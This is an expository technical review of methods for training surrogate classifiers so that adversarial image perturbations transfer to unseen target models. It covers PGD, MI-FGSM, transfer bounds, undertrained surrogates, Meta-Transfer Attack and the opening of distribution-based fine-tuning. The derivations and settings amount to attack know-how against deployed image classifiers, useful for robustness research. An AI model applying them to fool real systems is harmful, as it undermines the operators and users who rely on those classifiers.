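# Surrogate models trained or fine-tuned to make adversarial examples transfer

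## What is a surrogate model, and what does training it for transfer mean?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus". An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. An attacker can find the alteration using the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the label is wrong and that training reduces. The loss is a differentiable function of the pixels, and its derivative with respect to them, called the input gradient, gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make an error more likely. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute this gradient.

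Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives it only limited protection, because adversarial examples transfer. A picture that fools one network often fools another with different weights or a different architecture. An attacker can craft the picture on their own network, the surrogate model, and then send it to the network they want to fool, the target model.

Most research on transfer attacks refines the attack and leaves the surrogate unchanged. A smaller body of work instead retrains or fine-tunes the surrogate so that examples crafted on it fool other models more often, and then runs a standard attack.

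### What the attacker has to work with

*Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual threat model, meaning what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker cannot see the target's weights, architecture or gradients, and cannot query it by sending it images and observing its outputs. The attacker does have the target's training dataset and one or more ordinary pretrained classifiers. A classifier that the attacker uses to train the surrogate is called a reference model.

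The ban on queries separates this setting from other "black-box" attacks, many of which estimate the target's gradient from its outputs. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, defend the ban by noting that an operator can restrict access to outputs or cap the number of queries. The threat model also gives the attacker the target's training data. This is a fair assumption for a target trained on a public image collection such as ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but it may well be false for a company's private model.

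### PGD and MI-FGSM

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues. Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its true label, $f$ for the surrogate and $L$ for its loss. Starting from $x$ or from a random point near it, PGD repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

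Each pixel moves by the step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of the input gradient. The operator $\Pi$ then clips each pixel to within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of its original value. A common setting is a budget of 16/255 with ten steps of 1.6/255. This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on one chosen wrong label, and is much harder to transfer.

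The simplest relative of PGD, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. The relative that matters most for transfer is MI-FGSM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_{x} L(f(x^t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_{x} L(f(x^t), y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

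The factor $\mu$ sets how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. Momentum steadies the direction of the attack and carries it past poor local maxima, small peaks in the surrogate's loss where plain PGD would stop. The method won the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017 and remains the usual baseline.

### Counting successes

The transfer success rate is the share of a set $A$ of adversarial examples, crafted on the surrogate, that the target gets wrong:

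$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{target}}(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big].$$

The formula doesn't account for how the target classifies the clean image, so errors the target would have made anyway can count as successful attacks. Qin and colleagues avoid this by attacking only images that the target classifies correctly, but not everyone does. Some papers, including Miller and Vosoughi's, report the target's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a better attack.

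The perturbation budget also matters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the most common protocol, an untargeted attack at 16/255, "can overestimate genuine transferability". The distortion is heavy, any misclassification counts as success, and changing the surrogate alone can produce high success rates. For methods that contribute only a new surrogate, results at smaller budgets or with chosen target labels therefore deserve more weight.

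A success rate is also an average, and an attacker may want to know whether a particular example will transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) asked whether this can be predicted. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tried them all on 100 targets that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. The chance of transfer had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the examples, but only 0.02 among versions of the same image, so the choice of image mattered far more than the choice of perturbation. They conclude that transfer is a poor tool for an attacker who can't risk a failed attempt. However, their examples sat just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, and transfer may well be easier to predict for a PGD attack that uses its full perturbation budget.

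### Why attacks overfit an ordinary surrogate

An attack can succeed almost every time on the surrogate and still fail on nearly all other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran over one hundred attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Their figures for three basic attacks on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN), show this gap. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also CNNs, while ViT is a vision transformer, which uses attention between image patches. I-FGSM is PGD without the random start.

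| Success rate (%), crafted on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM (ten steps, momentum) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

In the first two rows, nine more steps double the success rate on the surrogate but lower it on every other model. The extra steps exploit peculiarities of this ResNet-50 that the other models don't share. Adding momentum (MI-FGSM) recovers some of the lost transfer, but it still fools the transformer only about one time in seven.

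Qin and colleagues argue that a good classifier makes a poor surrogate because of its training objective. Ordinary training optimizes a network to label the training images correctly. The attack depends on the direction in which the loss increases as the image changes, which is not part of that objective. Two networks can therefore agree on nearly every label and still have quite different input gradients. If the attacker follows one network's gradient to a local peak in its loss, the other network's loss may not rise.

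### Smoothness, gradient similarity and a lower bound

Gradient similarity and smoothness are two common explanations for why adversarial examples transfer well between some pairs of models. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients on the same image. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Smoothness describes how slowly a model's input gradient changes as the image changes. A model is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ times the distance the image moves, so a small $\beta$ means a smooth model. A Taylor expansion shows how both properties affect transfer. If the attacker moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately $\epsilon$ times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine between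 the two gradients. If the target is $\beta$-smooth, the error in this approximation is at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$, so a small $\beta$ keeps the approximation accurate over the whole step.

*TRS* (2021), a paper about building ensembles whose members do not share weaknesses, made this precise. For a surrogate $F$ and a target $G$, both $\beta$-smooth, and a targeted attack whose total (Euclidean) size is at most $\epsilon$, it proves that

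$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\geq\; (1-q) - (r_F + r_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+q) + c_F(1-q)}{\epsilon + c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-q)}{\epsilon + c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2S}.$$

Here $q$ bounds the chance that the attack fails on the surrogate, $r_F$ and $r_G$ are the two models' error rates on clean images, and $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity over all inputs and labels. The terms $c_F$ and $c_G$ measure how the attack changes each model's loss, relative to the length of its gradient, with a correction of $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ for curvature. Rougher models make both terms worse for the attacker. The proof expands the losses as above, rewrites the product of the gradients as a cosine, and uses Markov's inequality to get from losses to a probability.

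The bound is numerically very weak, even under favorable assumptions. Suppose the attack never fails on the surrogate, neither model errs on clean images, $c_F$ takes its best possible value of $-\epsilon$, and $c_G$ is negligible. The bound is then $1 - \sqrt{2-2S}$, which is above zero only if the similarity exceeds one half at every input. It is useful for identifying the quantities that matter for transfer, but not for predicting success rates.

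*TRS* also proves an upper bound showing that adversarial examples transfer little between smooth models with orthogonal gradients. Without smoothness, orthogonal gradients don't guarantee low transfer, because two decision boundaries can run very close together while the gradients stay orthogonal almost everywhere. Smoothness strengthens the link between gradient similarity and transfer, but smooth models still need similar gradients for adversarial examples to transfer well.

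*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) had earlier identified the complexity of the surrogate and the vulnerability of the target as factors in transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reworked the newer bound from the attacker's side. An attacker can measure the surrogate's smoothness and train for it without access to the target, but can't do the same for similarity to an unknown target and has to use a proxy. Smoothness and similarity also don't always improve together. Surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that seeks flat regions of the loss, beat smoother surrogates trained with a penalty on the input gradient in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10, but lost 11 of 12 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

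### From undertrained surrogates to surrogates trained for transfer

Experiments with stopping training early gave the first sign that attackers were choosing the wrong surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi trained five CNN architectures for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved the weights along the way. They called a model fully trained at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, and undertrained at any earlier epoch, when the loss was higher. The undertrained models turned out to be better surrogates, even though they are by definition worse classifiers.

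With a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), MI-FGSM examples made on a fully trained CIFAR-10 ResNet18 reduced a GoogLeNet target's accuracy to 26.6%, while those made on the best undertrained ResNet18 reduced it to 5.6%. On ImageNet, using an undertrained DenseNet121 instead of a fully trained one lowered a ResNet18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%. MobileNetV2 was the exception. Undertraining it on ImageNet improved transfer very little, and it was the only architecture whose loss curvature did not dip partway through training. A regression on gradient similarity and curvature, with a constant for each surrogate architecture, explained 68% of the variance in the targets' accuracy under attack.

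Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, confirmed that early stopping improves transfer, but found a smaller gain on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At the much tighter perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised a ResNet-50 surrogate's average success over ten targets from 56.1% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, but only from 17.8% to 20.0% on ImageNet. When they changed the point at which the learning rate drops, the peak in transfer moved with it. So the benefit seems to depend less on how short training is than on where in the loss landscape it stops.

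Undertraining only selects among weights that ordinary training visits. Miller and Vosoughi suggested that better surrogates probably existed and that researchers should look for them. A year later, Qin and colleagues made transfer part of the training objective. They optimised the weights of a "meta-surrogate" so that attacks on it would fool a set of reference models. They describe this as the first attempt of its kind.

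### Four objectives and one test

Later methods keep the plan and disagree about what the surrogate should be trained to do. Their objectives fall into four kinds:

- Fool reference models directly. The attacker crafts examples on the surrogate during training, feeds them to the reference models, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to raise the reference models' loss.
- Match the data distribution's gradient. Fine-tuning pulls the surrogate's input gradient towards the direction in which an image becomes less typical of its class. Any competent target has to learn something about that distribution, so the data takes the place of the missing target.
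- Agree with another model. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate until its predictions resemble those of an independently trained model, or trains a new surrogate from a teacher's outputs, which is distillation.
- Seek flat regions of the loss. The attacker looks for weights around which small changes leave the loss almost unaltered. This flatness belongs to the space of weights, whereas smoothness in the bound above belongs to the space of images, and one need not bring the other.

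The first and third kinds use other models during training, which can make their results misleading. If a surrogate is trained to fool a particular ResNet, its adversarial examples will fool that ResNet. The result that matters is success on held-out targets, which are models that played no part in training, tuning or selecting the surrogate.

Selection is the easiest of these to overlook. Miller and Vosoughi reported results from the intermediate epoch that did best on the same targets they were attacking. This probably did little harm, because the same epoch was best across their targets for every attack but one, but an attacker who couldn't query the targets could not have chosen the epoch this way. Gubri and colleagues chose their stopping epoch using separate images and a separate set of models.

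Held-out targets also vary in how similar they are to anything the attacker used. A second ResNet trained from new random weights is technically held out, but it is a weak test. Wang and colleagues recommend a mixture of CNNs, transformers and defended models, because a method's success on ordinary targets does not reliably predict its success on defended ones.

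## Can a surrogate be trained directly to produce attacks that fool other models?

Qin and colleagues released their method, Meta-Transfer Attack (MTA), as a preprint in September 2021. The version they published at the AAAI conference in 2023 keeps the method, adds stronger baselines and corrects some results sharply downwards, so it is more reliable where the two disagree.

### The two-level objective

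Write $M_\theta$ for the surrogate with weights $\theta$, $F_1, \dots, F_N$ for the reference models, and $A(M_\theta, x, y)$ for the adversarial example that an attack on the surrogate makes from image $x$ with label $y$. MTA looks for the weights that solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_i(A(M_\theta, x, y)),\, y\big)\right].$$

At the lower level of each training round, an attack on the surrogate generates a batch of adversarial examples. At the upper level, an optimiser updates the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to raise the reference models' loss on these examples. The reference models' weights stay fixed.

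Although the meta-surrogate has the form of a classifier, training with this objective improves its input gradient and does not reward correct classification. The label enters the objective only through the loss that the attack maximizes.

An attacker with several models would normally attack them all at once, for example by following the gradient of their average output. MTA uses the same models only to train the surrogate, then attacks the surrogate alone. It isn't obvious why this should help, since attacking the reference models directly already raises their loss. Qin and colleagues credit the closed loop of attacking, measuring transfer and updating, but this describes the procedure more than it explains the gain. A plausible reason is that a direct attack fits a new perturbation to the reference models for every image, so it can exploit their quirks on that image. The surrogate has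 to produce good perturbations for the whole training set from one set of weights, which makes it harder to rely on such quirks.

### Why the sign function blocks training

PGD, the obvious choice for the attack $A$, discards information that training needs. Suppose an image has three pixels and the surrogate's input gradient on it is $(0.6, -0.3, 0.1)$. PGD keeps only the signs, so it moves the pixels by equal amounts in the directions $(+1, -1, +1)$. If a slight change to the surrogate's weights makes the gradient $(0.61, -0.29, 0.10)$, the signs stay the same, and so do the adversarial image and the reference model's loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to the weights is therefore zero, so the optimiser cannot use it to improve the surrogate.

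Researchers who train networks with on-off units know this problem well. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) describes the usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, which keeps the threshold when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. Qin and colleagues changed the attack itself instead. Their Customized PGD replaces the sign of the input gradient $g$ with a sum of three terms:

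$$g_1 = \frac{g}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad g_t = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{g}{\operatorname{mean}_j |g_j|}\right), \qquad g_s = \operatorname{sign}(g),$$

$$g_{ens} = g_1 + \gamma_1 g_t + \gamma_2 g_s, \qquad x^{k} = \operatorname{Clip}\left(x^{k-1} + \frac{\epsilon_c}{T}\, g_{ens}\right).$$

The first term is the gradient scaled so that its absolute values add up to one. The second is a smooth version of the sign function. Dividing by the mean keeps typical values on the curved part of arctan, between its nearly straight and flat parts. The third is the ordinary sign, which guarantees every pixel a minimum change. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are both 0.01. $T$ is the number of steps. The clip only keeps pixels within the legal range of 0 to 255, so the constant $\epsilon_c$ controls the size of the perturbation.

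For the three-pixel gradient the absolute values add up to 1 and their mean is one third, which gives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised gradient $g_1$ | 0.600 | −0.300 | 0.100 |
| Arctan term $g_t$ | 0.677 | −0.467 | 0.186 |
| Sign term $g_s$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Step direction $g_{ens}$ | 0.617 | −0.315 | 0.112 |

If a change in the weights now shifts the gradient to $(0.61, -0.29, 0.10)$, the adversarial image changes too, and so does the reference model's loss.

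Customized PGD is used only to train the surrogate. In the main experiments, attacks on the trained surrogate use ordinary PGD with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 15/255.

### The update for one step and one reference model

With a single attack step, a single reference model $F$ and no clipping, the adversarial example is $x' = x + \epsilon_c\, g_{ens}$. The weights $\theta$ affect $x'$ only through the surrogate's input gradient, $g = \nabla_x L(M_\theta(x), y)$. The chain rule then gives

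$$\nabla_\theta L(F(x'), y) = \epsilon_c \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial g_{ens}}{\partial g}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L(F(x'), y), \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} = \nabla_\theta \nabla_x L(M_\theta(x), y).$$

The rightmost factor is the reference model's input gradient at the adversarial image, the direction in which its loss would rise further. The middle factor translates a wanted change in the image into a wanted change in the surrogate's input gradient. It expands to

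$$\frac{\partial g_{ens}}{\partial g} = \frac{\partial g_1}{\partial g} + \gamma_1 \frac{\partial g_t}{\partial g} + 0,$$

where the zero comes from the sign term. Under plain PGD the sign term is all there is, and the whole product vanishes. The remaining factor, $\partial g / \partial \theta$, is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the pixels and once with respect to the weights. Standard deep learning libraries can compute the product without ever storing that enormous matrix. The optimiser then takes an ordinary gradient step uphill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta L(F(x'), y)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

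The Taylor expansion behind the transfer bound also shows what this update does to the surrogate. For a small step,

$$L(F(x'), y) \approx L(F(x), y) + \epsilon_c\, g_{ens} \cdot \nabla_x L(F(x), y).$$

Only the dot product depends on $\theta$. Increasing it turns the surrogate's attack direction towards the reference model's input gradient. So for small steps, MTA trains the surrogate for gradient similarity, using the reference models in place of the unknown target.

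The "meta" in MTA's name refers to meta-learning, whose best-known algorithm has the same two levels. In Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, the lower level takes a training step on a new task and the upper level adjusts the starting weights so that this step works well. The second derivatives take a lot of computation, and leaving them out sped up computation by about a third with almost no loss of accuracy. The starting weights still get a useful training signal without them because they also affect the result directly. MTA can't leave out the second derivative, because its weights affect the reference models' outputs only through an input gradient and would get no training signal without it.

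### From three pixels to 3,072

In the three-pixel example, the normalised gradient is much larger than the two terms weighted 0.01, but on a real image those two terms are larger. This is because the normalised gradient spreads a total of one over every value in the image, while the other two terms don't shrink with image size.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the average size of a value in $g_1$ is 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. For a value of that size, the weighted arctan term contributes 0.005 and the weighted sign term 0.01, which together are 46 times as large as the normalised gradient. Even where the gradient is ten times its average size, the two terms together are six times as large. On an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the normalised gradient is negligible by comparison.

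In training, the arctan term passes back about ten times as much gradient as $g_1$ does at a value of average size, counting only the value's effect on its own step. The sign term passes back none. Customized PGD on real images is thus a softened sign attack in which most of the training gradient comes through the arctan term.

The ablations fit this arithmetic. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 surrogates once without the arctan term and once without the sign term, each time raising $\epsilon_c$ to make up for the lost perturbation size. Averaged over the five undefended targets, the full method succeeded 94.0% of the time and the version without the sign term 93.1%. Without the arctan term the average fell to 67.5%, below the 79.0% that MI-FGSM achieved when run directly on the reference models, with no surrogate training. On one target, SqueezeNet-A, removing the arctan term cut success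 from 94.9% to 58.5%. Without that term, the attack consists almost entirely of signs, and the optimiser can influence it only through a small normalised gradient.

The constant $\epsilon_c$ starts at 1,600, but it is multiplied by small weights. With a typical step of 0.015, it allows a total change of about 24 out of 255 if all steps push the same way. Training cuts $\epsilon_c$ by a tenth every 4,000 iterations, so this total falls to about 8 by the end of 60 epochs. The surrogate is therefore trained on perturbations that start larger than the test budget of 15 and end at about half of it.

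### CIFAR-10: eight reference models and eight targets

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues trained a small 13-layer ResNet as the surrogate. The eight reference models were three ResNets, three SeResNets (ResNets that also learn to weight their channels) and two MobileNets. Five of the eight targets were ordinary compact CNNs from the MobileNet, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet families. Two others, a ResNet-34 and a SeResNet-50, were adversarially trained, meaning their training data included adversarial examples. The last, FAST, is a publicly available robust model. The attack was untargeted.

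Plain PGD on the reference models fooled MobileNet-V3 51.8% of the time in the preprint, while PGD on the meta-surrogate reached 91.8%. The attack was the same, so the surrogate accounts for the 40 points. Better attacks on the reference models close part of this gap, as the conference results show:

| Success rate (%) on CIFAR-10 | MI-FGSM | MGAA | AEG | MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
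| ShuffleNet-V1 | 85.6 | 74.3 | 92.5 | 98.4 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 72.6 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| SqueezeNet-A | 83.7 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| SqueezeNet-B | 83.0 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| ResNet-34, adversarially trained | 28.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 56.1 |
| SeResNet-50, adversarially trained | 38.0 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| FAST | 15.9 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 |

MGAA also borrows from meta-learning, but uses it to improve each adversarial example, drawing a new set of models at every attack step. AEG (*Adversarial Example Games*; Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) is the more serious rival. It trains a generator, a network that turns an image into an adversarial version in one pass, against a classifier that learns at the same time to label the altered images correctly. As the classifier gets harder to fool, the generator has to find perturbations that don't depend on a weakness the classifier can easily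 fix.

MTA beats AEG on all five undefended targets, but by an average of only 3.7 percentage points, and by one point on MobileNet-V3. Like AEG's generator, a surrogate trained solely to supply a useful gradient turns an image and a label into a perturbation, so in that sense it is a generator too. Most of the 40-point gain over PGD may therefore come from training for transfer, and relatively little from using a surrogate. A surrogate does have practical advantages. Any gradient-based attack can run on it, and Qin and colleagues could train one on ImageNet, where they judged AEG's generator too computationally demanding.

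The results on defended targets need more caution. MTA fooled the two adversarially trained networks 96.5% and 97.1% of the time in the preprint, but 56.1% and 58.8% of the time in the conference paper. The later figures are far more believable, since success rates near 97% would have meant that adversarial training gave these networks no protection. The later figures are also more consistent with the 17.0% on FAST, where no method in the comparison reaches 18%. AEG does better than MTA on the defended ResNet-34, and Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because its generator trained against a classifier that learns to resist.

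They also trained a surrogate with a different architecture, a 22-layer DenseNet. It averages 89.4% on the undefended targets, compared with 90.3% for AEG, and AEG is ahead on five of the eight targets overall. For AEG, these figures don't support their conclusion that MTA outperforms the baselines with various backbones.

### ImageNet: one reference model

The ImageNet experiments are a harder test of the method because most of them give the attacker only one reference model. Qin and colleagues tested a 19-layer ResNet surrogate on 5,000 validation images, again with a perturbation budget of 15/255. In the best-known result, attacks from a surrogate trained against Inception-V3 fooled Inception-V4 90.9% of the time, compared with 69.0% for FIA, a strong baseline.

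*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes FIA, which attacks a model's internal features without changing its weights. FIA makes 30 copies of the image with random pixels removed, then averages the gradients of the true label's score with respect to a middle layer across the copies. Gradients for features that matter to the object stay large on average, while those for features that matter only to this particular network tend to cancel out. The attack then suppresses the features important to the object.

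The FIA paper reports a success rate of 83.5% for the same pair of models, compared with 69.0% in the MTA paper. It used a slightly larger perturbation budget of 16/255 and a different set of 1,000 images, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. The two papers' results for MI-FGSM on the same pair are much closer, at 41.6% and 38.1%. FIA probably performed below its best in the MTA comparison, so MTA's true advantage may be much smaller than 22 points.

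Qin and colleagues report their gains as relative increases, which are easy to misread as percentage points. They write that MTA improves on FIA by "about 31.7%" for Inception-V4, but this is a rise from 69.0% to 90.9%, or 21.9 percentage points. The largest improvement they report, 131.1%, is a rise from 29.3% to 67.7%.

The conference version added a tougher baseline, SI-NI-TIDIM, which combines momentum with gradients averaged or smoothed over scaled, shifted, resized and padded copies of the image. Each cell in the table below gives two averages for one reference model. The first is over the three undefended targets other than the reference model itself, and the second is over three targets defended by ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples crafted on other networks. MI-DI combines momentum with random resizing and padding. The last column shows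 results when PGD on the meta-surrogate is replaced with IR, an attack that discourages dependence between changes to different pixels.

| Reference model | MI-DI | FIA | SI-NI-TIDIM | MTA | MTA with IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 55.7 / 10.7 | 62.8 / 24.0 | 74.1 / 49.6 | 84.1 / 44.4 | 91.2 / 60.4 |
| Inception-V4 | 59.0 / 13.0 | 54.9 / 23.8 | 75.9 / 53.9 | 81.7 / 43.0 | 88.6 / 59.9 |
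| ResNet-152 | 73.0 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 40.7 | 71.4 / 60.8 | 70.3 / 56.2 | 71.7 / 59.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 59.0 / 18.6 | 57.4 / 30.1 | 76.4 / 59.2 | 48.1 / 20.1 | – |
| Inception-ResNet-V2, Inception surrogate | – | – | – | 64.0 / 37.7 | 65.6 / 41.0 |

When either of the two plain Inception networks is the reference model, MTA is clearly the best method on undefended targets. With ResNet-152 as the reference, it does no better than MI-DI, a much simpler attack that needs no training. On defended targets, SI-NI-TIDIM has a higher average than MTA for every reference model. MTA with its standard surrogate beats SI-NI-TIDIM in only 10 of the 24 combinations of reference model and held-out target.

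This comparison is a little unfair to MTA because it compares plain PGD on the new surrogate with several combined refinements on the old one. IR is a weak attack on its own, and the examples it makes on Inception-V3 fool Inception-V4 only 33.6% of the time. On the meta-surrogate, it reaches 95.5%. Counting the Inception surrogate for Inception-ResNet-V2, MTA with IR beats SI-NI-TIDIM in 16 of the 24 combinations. The obvious next experiment would be to run SI-NI-TIDIM on the meta-surrogate, which would separate the surrogate's contribution from the attack's.

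### The failure with Inception-ResNet-V2

The method works poorly when Inception-ResNet-V2 is the reference model. Attacks from a ResNet surrogate trained against it fooled Inception-V3 only 44.7% of the time, compared with 64.7% for MI-DI. Qin and colleagues thought the ResNet surrogate might be unsuited to this reference model, so they replaced it with a simplified Inception network, which is closer to it in design. The success rate rose to 64.3% on Inception-V3 and from 57.9% to 76.0% on ResNet-152. MI-DI was still marginally better on Inception-V3 and much better on Inception-V4, where it succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the new surrogate.

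Both surrogates fooled the reference model, Inception-ResNet-V2, 98.0% of the time. By this measure the first surrogate had learned its task as well as the new one, but what it had learned didn't carry over to other networks. Qin and colleagues say the new surrogate did better because it could more easily learn to fool Inception-ResNet-V2, but the first surrogate's overfitting to that model explains the results better. An attacker couldn't detect this overfitting from success on the reference model alone, and would need to test the surrogate on at least one other model kept out of training.

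MTA works better with more reference models. It fooled Inception-V3 70.7% of the time with ResNet-152 alone and 90.4% with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 added. On the best-defended target, an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-V2, success rose from 56.3% to 79.0%. Across three such groups of reference models and seven targets, MTA beat every baseline in 17 of 21 cases. Three of the four exceptions were on ResNet-101, which is closely related to models in every group and which direct attacks already fooled at least 94% of the time. However, this comparison omits SI-NI-TIDIM and FIA, so the baselines were weaker than in the comparison with a single reference model.

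All the targets in these ImageNet tables are CNNs. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the method scores only 20.4% on a vision transformer.

### How many attack steps to train through

The derivation above used one attack step. With more, the optimiser has to follow the influence of the weights through the whole attack, a technique called unrolling. Each step depends on the weights directly, and also on an image that earlier steps have already changed:

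$$\frac{dx^{k}}{d\theta} = \left(I + \frac{\epsilon_c}{T}\frac{\partial g_{ens}}{\partial x^{k-1}}\right)\frac{dx^{k-1}}{d\theta} + \frac{\epsilon_c}{T}\frac{\partial g_{ens}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last term is the direct influence. The bracket carries the earlier influence forward and contains the curvature of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels. The brackets from many steps are multiplied together, so the signal can grow or fade. Memory use also rises, because the computer has to store the intermediate results of every step.

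In the preprint, Qin and colleagues found that transfer on CIFAR-10 improved as they increased the number of unrolled steps to seven, then declined. This is a little surprising, because the final attack takes ten steps and one might expect training to work best with the same number. On ImageNet they unrolled only two steps.

In other two-level problems, unrolling for longer can make derivatives worse. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand, 2022) proved that on simple quadratic problems, a large step size can keep the computed derivative from starting to converge for many steps, even while the solution is improving. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) traced the cause and showed that leaving the early steps out of the derivative reduces the problem and saves memory. This may help explain the peak at seven, but the theory doesn't apply directly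 because it concerns algorithms that approach a fixed solution, whose derivative the unrolled one is meant to approximate. MTA differentiates a short attack that isn't meant to converge, and for that attack the unrolled derivative is exact. Growing or fading signals are at least as likely a cause. Later two-level methods have not settled the question. One of them, *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026), extends the formulation to the attack's starting point.

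The target models supplied no gradients during training, but they may not have been fully held out. The preprint describes measuring success on them every 250 iterations, and the switch to an Inception surrogate followed poor results on them. If the choice of weights or of seven steps also relied on such measurements, the reported success rates are somewhat too high.

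## Can fine-tuning make a surrogate's gradient follow the data distribution?

MTA learns from reference models, so its surrogate can overfit to them, as happened with Inception-ResNet-V2. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA), which uses no reference models. DRA fine-tunes an ordinary pretrained classifier so that its input gradient points in a direction set by the training data. The attacker then runs a standard attack, usually PGD, on the fine-tuned surrogate.

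### The hypothesis

Classifiers trained on the same dataset mostly agree on new images from the same distribution but make many more errors on images from outside it. Zhu and colleagues infer that an attacker should target the distribution, which all the models share, rather than one model's decision boundary.

Let $p_D(x|y)$ be the probability density of images $x$ with label $y$. A typical photograph of a school bus has a high density under the label "school bus". According to the hypothesis, an untargeted attack should move the image to where the density for its own class is low, because the image will be hard for any model to classify there. A targeted attack should move the image to where the density for the target class is high, because every model will then return the target label.

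The argument is stronger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. If an image looks like a typical school bus, any competent model should label it a school bus. For an untargeted attack, making an image untypical of its class may not be enough, because untypical images can still be easy to classify. For example, random noise of up to 16/255 per pixel makes a photograph very unlike the training images, yet most classifiers still label most such photographs correctly.

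### The score and Langevin sampling

Nobody knows the density $p_D(x|y)$ for real photographs, but an attacker only needs to know the direction in which it increases fastest, which methods from image generation can estimate. The score, $\nabla_x \log p_D(x|y)$, is the gradient of the log density and points in the direction that most quickly makes an image more typical of its class. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, the score is $\mu - x$, which points to the mean from either side and is zero at the mean.

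Langevin sampling uses the score to produce images. It starts from any image and repeats the step

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha \nabla_x \log p_D(x_{t-1}|y) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. As the steps get smaller and more numerous, $x_t$ becomes a random sample from $p_D(x|y)$.

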